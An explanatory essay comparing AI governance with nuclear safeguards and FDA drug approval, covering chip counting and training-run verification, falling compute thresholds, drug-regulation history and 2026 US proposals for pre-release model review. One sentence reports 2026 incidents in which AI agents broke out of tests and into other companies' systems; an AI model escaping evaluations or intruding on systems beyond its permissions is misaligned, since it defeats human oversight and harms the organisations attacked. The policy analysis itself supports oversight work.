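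Large training runs are also hard to hide, because they use enough power for an electricity company to notice. California's 2025 law on frontier models covers those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP would keep about 32,000 chips busy for 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes.

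But a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it helps make the product without becoming part of it. Uranium goes into the bomb, so a government that gives up its uranium can't keep the weapon. Inspectors could find every chip in a data centre and still not know which models the chips had trained or where the copies were.

### How could inspectors check a training run?

Inspectors would first need to know how many chips a site had. Like a reactor's fuel assemblies, chips are separate objects, and they can carry serial numbers, so the site's records should match its stock exactly.

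Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge whether a country is keeping its promises. She considered how complex each would be, whether it required cooperation between governments, who would want it and how long it would take to set up. She discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Krawec's rating of feasibility |
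| --- | --- | --- |
| Database of open sources | A public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond what the law requires | Developers publish more about their compute, outside audits and safety tests | Medium |
| Itemised list of the nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of the chips, memory, network and cooling equipment at a data centre | Low |

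These ratings reflect how easily someone could start using each tool, not how likely it is to detect cheating. Independent researchers could build the database without anyone's permission, but a developer would be unlikely to announce a secret training run. An equipment list would reveal much more, but Krawec rates it low because no international body has the power to demand one.

The database would be most useful alongside other evidence. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Analysts check the entries for their assigned countries and compare them with what governments declare and what inspectors find. An AI agency could do the same. If shipping records showed thousands of chips going to a company that had declared none, inspectors would know to question that company.

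Even a perfect count would not tell inspectors what the chips were doing, since the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed a way to check this in 2023. Simplified a little, it works like this:

1. An agency registers chips as they leave the factory, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.
2. While a model is training, each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the model's weights at that moment.
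3. The developer keeps a full record of the run, including the training data, the code and saved copies of the weights.
4. Inspectors read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips, and the developer has to show which declared run produced each one.
5. Inspectors repeat short stretches of the declared training on a computer that both sides trust. If they get the same weights, the record is probably genuine.

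Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent, are working on a secret run. The chance that a random sample of 300 chips includes at least one of these is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Inspectors at a large plutonium plant have worse odds of detecting missing material, because measurement errors can hide so much of it.

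The calculation assumes that the chips record their work accurately and that the agency knows about the data centre. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which Krawec cites, Mauricio Baker and four colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification that governments could use in case one failed. These included security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and measures that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. They concluded that governments could eventually verify an agreement this way, but that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

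Developers may also object to handing over their training data and code, which are among their most valuable secrets. And some important facts would not show up in the chips' records. Brundage gives the example of a company that switches off a safety feature because it is slowing the company's automated research, a change that could leave the chips running just as before.

### What would inspectors miss?

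Afina and Lewis (2023) object in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that nuclear materials leave tiny, measurable traces, whereas AI is essentially software and so very hard to contain. The objection is strong against any plan to track model weights, but weak against counting chips in a data centre that draws 45 megawatts.

Nuclear accounting works because removing plutonium from a plant leaves a shortfall in its inventory. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors taking stock would find nothing missing. Brundage wants inspectors to make sure that nobody carries weights out on a thumb drive, but they would have to watch the staff and the computer network, which is closer to security work than to accounting. Someone with a stolen copy could also run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. As RSIS points out, any ordinary-looking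 office could be a base for the criminal use of AI.

Horowitz and Kahn make a different objection in AI Frontiers. They describe the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equally good ones.

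This is a good reason to doubt that the United States could withhold chips from China for long, but a weaker reason to doubt that inspectors could count them. Counting chips requires access, not a monopoly on making them. The IAEA inspects enrichment plants in countries that built their own. If China agreed to declare its chip factories, inspectors would have more work but could still count the chips. Smuggling is a problem in either case, because smuggled chips are undeclared.

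Another common objection to an IAEA for AI is that private companies lead AI development. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* includes it in a summary of the case against such an agency. But private companies also run many nuclear power stations, and IAEA inspectors can enter them because the companies' governments have agreed. Governments could agree to the same for data centres.

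States may not want AI inspections enough to agree on them. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and what the threat is. When the IAEA was founded in 1957, everyone knew what an atomic bomb did to a city. Stewart wrote that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, and Wasil found that experts still disagreed about this a year later. The incidents of 2026 made some of the danger less hypothetical by showing that AI agents can break out of tests and into other companies' systems, but they were far less serious than the bombing of Hiroshima.

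Without agreement on what the threat is, it is hard to decide what quantity should worry inspectors. The IAEA's inspectors worry about a loss of 8 kg of plutonium because that might be enough for a bomb, but no particular number of chips turns a harmless model into a dangerous one. According to Horowitz and Kahn, even an old and crude bomb transforms a country's position in the world, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually as models improve.

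### Why would a limit on compute go out of date?

AI's closest equivalent to the 8 kg is a threshold for training compute, such as California's 10²⁶ FLOP. But developers keep getting the same ability from less compute, for example through better model designs or training data. If efficiency improves threefold a year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train will take 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after three years. If it improves sixfold a year, that falls to 10²⁶ ÷ 6³, or about 5 × 10²³.

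The table shows what this would mean for an inspector, using the same assumptions about the H100 as before:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute for the same ability after three years | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| Threefold | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,200 | 1.7 megawatts |
| Sixfold | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 150 | 0.2 megawatts |

The chips in the last row would fit in one room. Newer chips each do more work, so the real number could be even lower.

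A small enrichment plant can be just as hard to find. But the amount of material needed for a bomb has not fallen as fast as the compute needed for training. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Even if a skilled designer can now manage with 1 kg, that is a sixfold reduction in about eighty years. At the slower of the two rates, training compute would fall by the same factor in less than two years.

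How fast efficiency improves is uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval ran from five months to 14, or from 5.3-fold a year down to 1.8-fold. Threefold is therefore close to their central estimate and sixfold is just beyond the fast end, though some later estimates are higher. Some improvements also seem to help only in very large runs, so a small secret project might not get the full benefit.

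Many people would not need to train a model, because some developers publish their weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and inspectors cannot recall the copies. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had matched the best closed ones after five to 22 months, depending on the test. In 2025 it estimated an average delay of about three months, using an index that combined many tests. Test scores may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, and the delay could grow if their developers stopped publishing. But if the delay is close to these figures, an ability that first appears in a closely watched data centre could be available in a downloadable model within a year or two.

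### Could inspectors keep up?

Defenders of inspection can reply that efficiency also helps whoever has the most chips, so the most capable new model will probably still come from one of the largest data centres. Inspectors could examine it there before anyone could reproduce it cheaply. Brundage thinks it may be very feasible to track the ten largest data centres, because each costs billions of dollars, but much harder to track the top hundred.

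This would give governments a head start rather than lasting control. If inspectors could reliably find any group of 1,000 chips or more, a training run that needs 32,000 chips today would remain detectable for a little over three years if the yearly gain were threefold, and just under two if it were sixfold. Wasil argues that an agreement should aim to gain time for research on controlling advanced AI, not to delay advanced AI forever, and two or three years would be valuable for that purpose. The head start would disappear if the developer published the weights or a thief copied them.

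The warning time might also be too short to stop a project already under way. Governments counted on about a year's warning under the 2015 agreement with Iran. Brundage says the equivalent period for AI could conceivably be hours or even seconds, though he thinks the most dangerous activities might take months.

An agency could lower its threshold as efficiency improved. At the threefold annual rate, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 4 × 10²⁴ after three years to cover the same dangerous ability. But far more organisations can assemble 1,200 chips than 32,000, and most of them would be doing ordinary work. Each cut would therefore give inspectors more sites to visit and burden more harmless companies.

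To slow the fall, governments could try to stop the efficiency gains causing it. The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban research that advanced AI towards superintelligence or made the treaty harder to verify. The paper claims that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledges that new methods could weaken it and that the political will does not exist. The ban is logical because a limit on chips cannot last if researchers are free to find ways to do more with fewer chips. But a better training method can be a short piece of code or an idea in somebody's head, so inspectors would have to police knowledge, which the nuclear system mostly avoids.

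Another option is to limit what models can do rather than how much compute goes into them. OpenAI's 2023 proposal allowed for either kind of threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Altman and Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards before each further step. Efficiency gains would not weaken such a limit. But inspectors can't test a model that they don't know exists, so they would still want to count chips to find the models.

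Defenders can also point out that nuclear safeguards were improvised, and that the IAEA gained some of its main powers only after it had missed Iraq's secret programme. It would be unfair to expect an AI agency to start out better than the IAEA did. But the IAEA had decades to get better at finding the same two materials, whereas an AI agency would be looking for something that kept getting smaller, and its ability to detect it would have to improve faster than it shrank.

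The United States and China would have the most chips to declare, and the IAEA has never had to police a rivalry like theirs. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that his government "rejects" global regulation of AI. Two months later, Guterres asked for a worldwide framework for AI risks, with international oversight, within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

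OpenAI suggested in 2023 that companies could begin before any government required them to. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, which would support independent evaluators inside each developer, according to 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*. They have not agreed on whether the Authority should test models itself, and even if it does, it will have no way to count the chips in a Chinese data centre.

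## How did drug disasters lead to approval before sale?

Nobody may sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has approved it, so the agency can intervene earlier than an IAEA inspector, who checks plants that already exist. Congress created this power in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, each after a drug disaster.

### A poison that was legal to sell

Doctors had used sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, safely for some time as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that southern customers wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, points out that the law did not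 require safety tests, and that medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

Massengill began shipping "Elixir Sulfanilamide" in early September. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa told the American Medical Association about several deaths. The association identified the solvent as the poison in its laboratory and issued a public warning. The FDA heard about the deaths on 14 October from a doctor in New York. Many of the victims were children with sore throats.

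By then Massengill had sent telegrams that asked for the product back but didn't say it could kill. The FDA insisted on a stronger message and put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. They questioned 200 salesmen and read thousands of order slips. One inspector found a bottle on a victim's grave, where the family had left it by custom. The FDA recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons.

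The remainder, less than six gallons, killed about a hundred people. Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, written soon after the events, put the deaths at 73 to over 90. Later counts are higher, at 105 in AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* and 107 in Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’*.

The FDA could seize the drug only because of its name. An elixir contains alcohol, and this product had none, so the label was false. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it. Walter Campbell, who ran the agency, complained that he had to act on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding".

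### The 1938 Act

A bill to replace the old drug law had been before Congress since 1933. Cavers, a law professor who had helped to draft it, explained that it kept the FDA as a policing body that acted after a violation. He thought a system of licences would have been politically impossible, and doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific problems it raised. He conceded that the elixir might well have killed people even if Congress had already passed the bill. The FDA would have had a better reason to seize the drug, but only once it was on sale.

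The deaths hastened the law's passage and also changed its content. Congress added a section on new drugs, meaning those that experts did not generally recognise as safe. Before selling a new drug, a company had to submit an application with reports of its safety tests, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The government could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe.

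If the government did nothing, however, the company could start selling after 60 days, which officials could extend to 180. This default mattered because the FDA had only a handful of medical officers to review more than 500 applications a year. *Part III*, a chapter of the agency's official history, counts 13,000 applications by 1962. One of the officers, Frances Kelsey, recalled that many of her colleagues worked part-time for low pay and sympathised with the industry. She remembered at least one drug that went on sale because the 60 days had run out.

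The Act also had few rules for supervising experiments with unapproved drugs, which companies could send to qualified experts for testing.

### Why did thalidomide never go on sale in the United States?

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in many countries also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. In 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. The application was the second one assigned to Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA.

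She had unusually relevant experience. As a student in 1937, she had worked in the laboratory whose animal tests confirmed that the elixir's solvent, not the sulfanilamide or the flavouring, had killed people. During the Second World War, she had studied how rabbits break down quinine and found that their embryos could not.

Kelsey refused the thalidomide application because the evidence of safety consisted largely of doctors' testimonials. She did not yet know that the drug caused birth defects. Each time the company submitted more material, a new 60-day period began. In December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* published reports of nerve damage in patients, which seemed to her a strange side effect for a simple sleeping pill. She suspected that the company had known about the nerve damage, and began to wonder what the drug might do to a foetus.

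In November 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked thalidomide to babies born with shortened or missing limbs. The drug affected about 10,000 children worldwide, according to Smithsonian magazine. The following spring, Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application to sell it in the United States.

The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* credits Kelsey with saving perhaps thousands of people from death or lifelong disability. She deserves the credit, but the delay was so valuable partly because patients in other countries were already taking the drug, and evidence from their cases emerged while she waited. If the United States had been the first country to consider thalidomide, a year's delay would have revealed much less.

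Her refusal also did not keep the drug entirely out of the United States. Under the exemption for experiments, Richardson-Merrell had sent thalidomide to more than 1,200 doctors, who gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, some of them pregnant. The United States had 17 reported cases of birth defects linked to the drug.

### A bill about prices

Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 for a different reason. He believed that patients were paying too much and that extravagant advertising misled them, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012). Spending on prescription drugs was rising, and *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes drug prices as a growing economic strain on Americans.

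His bill aimed to lower prices, but it did not have enough support in the Senate. To revive the bill, he drew the press's attention to thalidomide in July 1962. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, recounts that the FDA drafted new provisions on safety and testing, while Congress removed most of the provisions on price competition. Both houses then passed the bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

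The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* required a company to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. The company had to provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts, including studies in people. A controlled study compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. The law also ended the 60-day default, so a drug could not be sold until the government approved it.

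| | Before 1938 | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence needed before sale | None | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| If the FDA does nothing | The drug is already on sale | Sales can begin after 60 days | The drug stays off the market |
| Tests on people | No federal rules | Qualified experts only, with little oversight | Animal tests first; records; consent in most cases |
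| After sale | Seizure if the label is false or the drug is impure | Seizure if dangerous; suspension if new evidence shows a risk | Companies must report problems; the FDA can withdraw drugs that don't work |

The requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The requirement made more sense as an answer to Kefauver's complaint about advertising. An FDA history connects it to safety on the grounds that no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective, which is true at least when a patient takes an ineffective drug instead of an effective one.

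The rules on testing were a more direct response to thalidomide, though they might not have exposed the danger either. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) points out that the drug does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. The article dismisses both laws as "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It also wrongly claims that the 1962 law made companies show effectiveness before they could begin trials in people. Under the law, animal tests only had to justify a trial, and the evidence of effectiveness could come from the trial itself.

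### How does approval work now?

A company developing a drug today goes through roughly these steps:

1. It tests the drug in the laboratory and usually in animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it in people. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
2. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to perhaps 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose.
3. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients with the disease, to see whether it seems to work.
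4. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients, and usually assign the treatments at random.
5. The company submits the results. FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists review them, and the agency decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use.
6. If the FDA approves the drug, it also approves the label, which states the use, the dose and the known risks. The company must report side effects for as long as it sells the drug.

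The FDA's control therefore begins years before a drug goes on sale. A company that gave an experimental drug to patients without permission would break the law even if it never sold a dose. The old default still applies to trials, which can begin if the FDA does not respond, but selling a drug now requires the agency's approval.

Phase 3 depends on choosing in advance what to measure. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study of which of the agency's methods might suit AI, explains that the company and FDA staff agree on an "end point", a result that shows whether the drug has worked. For a heart drug, it might be the number of heart attacks. Some trials use surrogates instead, such as whether a tumour shrinks, because they give results sooner. But a tumour may shrink without the patient living any longer.

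Once a drug is approved for one use, doctors can also prescribe it for others. This can help patients who have no approved treatment, but it also means that people may take a drug in ways no trial has tested, such as for a different purpose or during pregnancy.

Trials are also too small to reveal every danger. If a side effect affects one person in 1,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. If it affects one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. If ten million people then took the drug, the rarer side effect would harm about 1,000 of them.

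### Were the older drugs any good?

The 1962 law also required the FDA to review the effectiveness of drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. The agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to convene panels of experts, who began work in 1966. By 1984 the review covered 3,443 products. The FDA had found 2,225 effective and 1,051, almost a third, not effective, and had yet to decide on 167.

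A drug could fail because its maker had never run a proper trial, so failing did not prove that the drug was useless. One maker of drugs containing bioflavonoids, compounds found in citrus fruit, submitted no adequate and well-controlled studies, and the FDA withdrew its approvals. The company argued that its products were exempt from the new law, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it in 1973. The share also counts products rather than prescriptions, so it does not mean that a third of patients had been taking ineffective drugs. Even so, companies had sold hundreds of products for years without good evidence that they worked.

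### Did the 1962 law cost more than it saved?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had reduced the number of new drugs. Companies introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many would have appeared without the amendments. He then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money that patients no longer wasted on ineffective ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on Americans' spending on prescription drugs.

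Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. They found that the number of new drugs for a given amount of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If Britain is a fair comparison, regulation explains part of the American decline, but much of it would have happened anyway.

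Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is harder to defend. He reasoned that if many of the older drugs had been ineffective, doctors would have learned this from experience and stopped prescribing them, and he saw little sign of this in the sales figures. But patients often recover on their own, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years and believe it works. The FDA's review suggests this happened often.

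Patients may also have lost less than the smaller number of new drugs suggests. *Need for NAMs*, a 2026 review of failures in drug development, mentions an argument that strict rules make companies choose their candidates more carefully. If so, the drugs they abandoned may have been mostly the weak ones.

Requiring approval before sale can also delay useful drugs. In the 1970s, several important drugs reached British patients years before American ones. Some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers rather than from the standard of evidence. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more staff, and the typical time to approve a new drug then fell by about half within a decade. The AI Now Institute warns that these fees give the industry some leverage over the FDA.

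The evidence as a whole suggests that the 1962 law removed many worthless products from the market, but also kept some useful drugs from patients or delayed them by years. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the net effect, because it depends on the value of drugs that no company developed.

### Vioxx

Approval does not prevent every disaster. In 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx, a Merck painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach than older ones. A trial of about 8,000 patients, published in 2000, found that those taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The label did not carry a warning about the result until 2002.

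Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after 46 of the 1,287 patients taking it in another trial had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 of the 1,299 taking a placebo. FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The danger of Vioxx was much harder to detect than that of the elixir, because heart attacks are common among the older people who take painkillers. No single doctor could tell which patients would have had one anyway. Exposing the danger took a large trial, and Merck had little reason to run one quickly once it was selling the drug. The FDA could not order a new warning and had to negotiate the wording with Merck.

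Some of the agency's staff also complained of pressure. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency doctors, cites a survey of FDA scientists by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which 18.4 per cent said they had been asked for non-scientific reasons to leave out or alter technical information or their conclusions. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but even a much smaller share would be worrying because the agency's decisions depend on trust in its reviewers.

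In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require label changes and further studies after approval. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA is still much weaker once a drug is on sale, when the company no longer needs the agency's permission to start earning money.

### What did approval depend on?

The first condition was that doctors could trace the harm to its source. In 1937 the victims had all taken the same red liquid, fallen ill within days and shown the same signs of kidney failure. Tracing the harm from thalidomide took about four years from the first sales, even though the defects were so rare that a cluster of them stood out. It is much harder to trace a harm that looks like an ordinary illness, as in the Vioxx case.

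Approval also assumes that the product stays the same. A trial of one batch is evidence about the next because both contain the same ingredients, and the AI Now Institute describes a drug as "a fixed object". Sulfanilamide had a good record as a tablet, but one new ingredient made the elixir lethal. A company that wants to make an important change to an approved drug therefore has to go back to the FDA.

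Congress could also require well-controlled studies in 1962 because scientists already knew how to run them. Such studies were rare in 1938, when Congress required only evidence of safety, but in 1948 British researchers had published a famous randomised trial of streptomycin, a treatment for tuberculosis.

Finally, companies needed American customers, and the FDA could keep a drug off the American market. Richardson-Merrell pressed Kelsey for more than a year and could point to over 40 countries that already used thalidomide, but it could not sell the drug in the United States without her agency's consent. The company could have paid a fine and kept selling, but a refusal blocked all legal sales. Doctors and insurers strengthen this power because they can decline to prescribe or pay for a drug even after the FDA approves it.

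## Could AI models be approved as drugs are?

The FDA approves a drug for a particular use after its maker has tested it on patients. Several proposals would apply a similar rule to AI, but they differ over whether the regulator would approve one use of a program, a finished product built on a general-purpose model, or the model itself.

### What would need approval?

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) is an early proposal that later authors often cite. Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, mainly had in mind programs that learn from data to do one job, such as steering a car. Most would need no approval. For the complex and dangerous ones, a company would have to show a federal agency that the program was safe and effective for its intended use, and that the company had taken satisfactory steps to prevent misuse.

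A self-driving car, for instance, might have to be as safe per mile as a typical vehicle driven in 2012. The agency could also approve a driving program for motorways only, and penalise anyone who used it elsewhere. The comparison with drugs is fairly convincing here, because the program does one task and governments already count road deaths.

Tutt thinks lawsuits would be too slow, since it is hard to trace harm from algorithms to a responsible person. But he concedes that it may be "almost impossible to know in advance when and how they will fail". One of his examples is Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities, and its engineers could only guess why. Tutt treats this unpredictability as a reason for expert review, but it is also a reason to doubt that experts would find the faults.

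The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) would extend approval to foundation models, general-purpose models such as GPT-4 on which other companies build products. It draws on interviews with 20 experts and takes the FDA's process for the riskiest medical devices as its guide. A model would pass through several stages:

1. The developer tells the regulator about a large training run before starting it.
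2. Outside auditors examine the trained model, and the developer must satisfy the regulator that it is safe before releasing it.
3. A company that builds a high-risk product on the model, such as a tool for hospitals, gets separate approval for that use.
4. After release, companies report incidents, and the regulator can make them restrict or withdraw the model.

The institute concedes that the cost could drive out smaller developers, that the FDA's methods suit narrow uses, and that a regulator would depend on the industry for expertise. It also concedes that there is no agreed way to develop such models safely. The regulator would therefore begin with light approval requirements and strict disclosure, then tighten the requirements as it learned. In the meantime, developers would still have to prove their models safe, though it is unclear what would count as proof. The article *An FDA for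 AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes a similar objection to demands that a model be "proven safe".

The AI Now Institute neither endorses nor rejects a new agency. It finds that FDA methods fit finished applications best, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a foundation model might cause. For those models it suggests looking at financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. It would still require developers to document their models and training data, so that others could evaluate the products built on them.

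The AI Now Institute adds that the organisation using an AI system often doesn't bear the risk. Patients take a drug hoping to benefit from it themselves. When an employer uses AI to screen job applicants, however, the employer gets most of the benefit, and a rejected applicant may not even know about the system, so a regulator would have to decide whose benefit to count.

### What did the US government do in 2026?

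In the spring, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, went on television and compared a planned system for reviewing frontier models to drug approval. About three weeks later, President Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), an opinion article, describes a leaked draft of the order. It would have given the government access to certain models for 90 days before launch, but only if the developers agreed. One clause ruled out reading the order as authorising compulsory licences.

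Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He said the order "could have been a blocker" and that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. According to press reports that Görgen cites, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and former White House AI adviser David Sacks had each spoken to Trump since the night before.

Görgen argues that the draft was never much like the FDA, because it gave the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which would have kept its results secret. The FDA is a civilian agency whose decisions companies can challenge in court. The secrecy matters, but the more basic difference is that the draft gave no one the power to refuse a release.

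On 2 June Trump signed another order. It asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A month later Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House adviser on AI, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI." He said an agency that required "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would slow progress.

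PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026), which covers the interview, also reports that a few weeks earlier the government had forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of its Mythos model and paused the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials could evidently stop a release without a licensing agency. Under a licensing law, developers would at least know in advance what evidence they needed and how they could appeal.

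Senator Warner's bill, introduced on 21 July, would require developers to give the NSA any frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST would determine which abilities make a model a serious risk. Its members would include government appointees and outside experts, some of them from AI developers. Members could not take part in decisions that would directly benefit them or their employers, but this safeguard is as limited as recusal was at the Cyber Safety Review Board.

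The bill would not let the NSA or the board block a release. The NSA could offer security guidance, but following it would be voluntary. The 1938 drug law also set a time limit, but officials could refuse an application before the time ran out.

In early August the administration finished its own voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, and it discussed the framework with companies the next day. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) quotes three unnamed people who said the framework would exempt open-weight models. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it. Warner's stricter version was still only a bill as autumn began.

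| | FDA drug approval | Draft order of May | August framework | Warner's bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Who examines the product? | FDA staff, using the company's trials | NSA | Not published | NSA |
| Time before release | Usually years, including trials | 90 days | Not published | At least 21 days |
| Can officials refuse? | Yes | No | No, since review is voluntary | No |

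The exemption for open models is practical, since Dahlkamp and colleagues note that these models do not yet match the best American products. But a check before release matters most for an open model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Warner's bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, which does not exclude open models. A developer that had failed to give the NSA access would have seven days to avoid a penalty by withdrawing the model and handing it over, but it could not fully withdraw an open model.

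### Approved for what use?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine what a real equivalent of the FDA for AI would need. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a power to veto what the company does next. It works for drugs partly because the regulator can identify the product and its maker, and has ways to measure the risks. They find that frontier AI fits some of these conditions poorly, starting with the difficulty of defining the product.

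The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for one use at a time. Severe side effects may be acceptable in a cancer treatment but not in a headache pill. People use a general-purpose model for many things, from translating a letter to searching software for security flaws. The value of the translations does not help a regulator decide how much hacking risk to accept. Developers also seldom make specific claims about such models that a regulator could test, as the AI Now Institute points out.

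Approving a model only for listed uses would solve this in theory, but the regulator would then have to judge hundreds of uses or forbid most of what customers want a general-purpose model for. The Ada Lovelace Institute's plan avoids some of this difficulty. One regulator would look at dangers that arise in many settings, such as help with cyberattacks, and existing agencies would judge particular uses in medicine or finance.

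This division seems workable, but the first regulator would mostly decide whether a model was too dangerous, with no clear benefit to weigh against the danger. That is closer to the 1938 law, which required only evidence of safety, than to the modern system.

### What result would count as a failure?

Reviewers of a drug trial have an agreed end point and also a rough idea of which side effects to look for. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, a common side effect that doctors know how to measure. It occurs often enough in trials for statisticians to estimate the risk.

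A regulator cannot run a trial whose end point is a catastrophe, so it would need a surrogate end point, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network during a test. This measures the model's ability, but the chance of a disaster also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and how well the targets defend themselves. Experts' estimates of these factors may differ by a factor of a hundred. Warner's bill leaves the choice of tests to the new board, so Congress would require early access before anyone had decided what result should cause alarm.

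One advantage AI testers have over drug companies is that they can repeat a test many times. If a model does something dangerous at random in one task out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 tasks would have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, but a test of 300,000 would have a 95 per cent chance. A trial with 300,000 patients would be too expensive for most drugs, but a developer may be able to run that many short tasks automatically.

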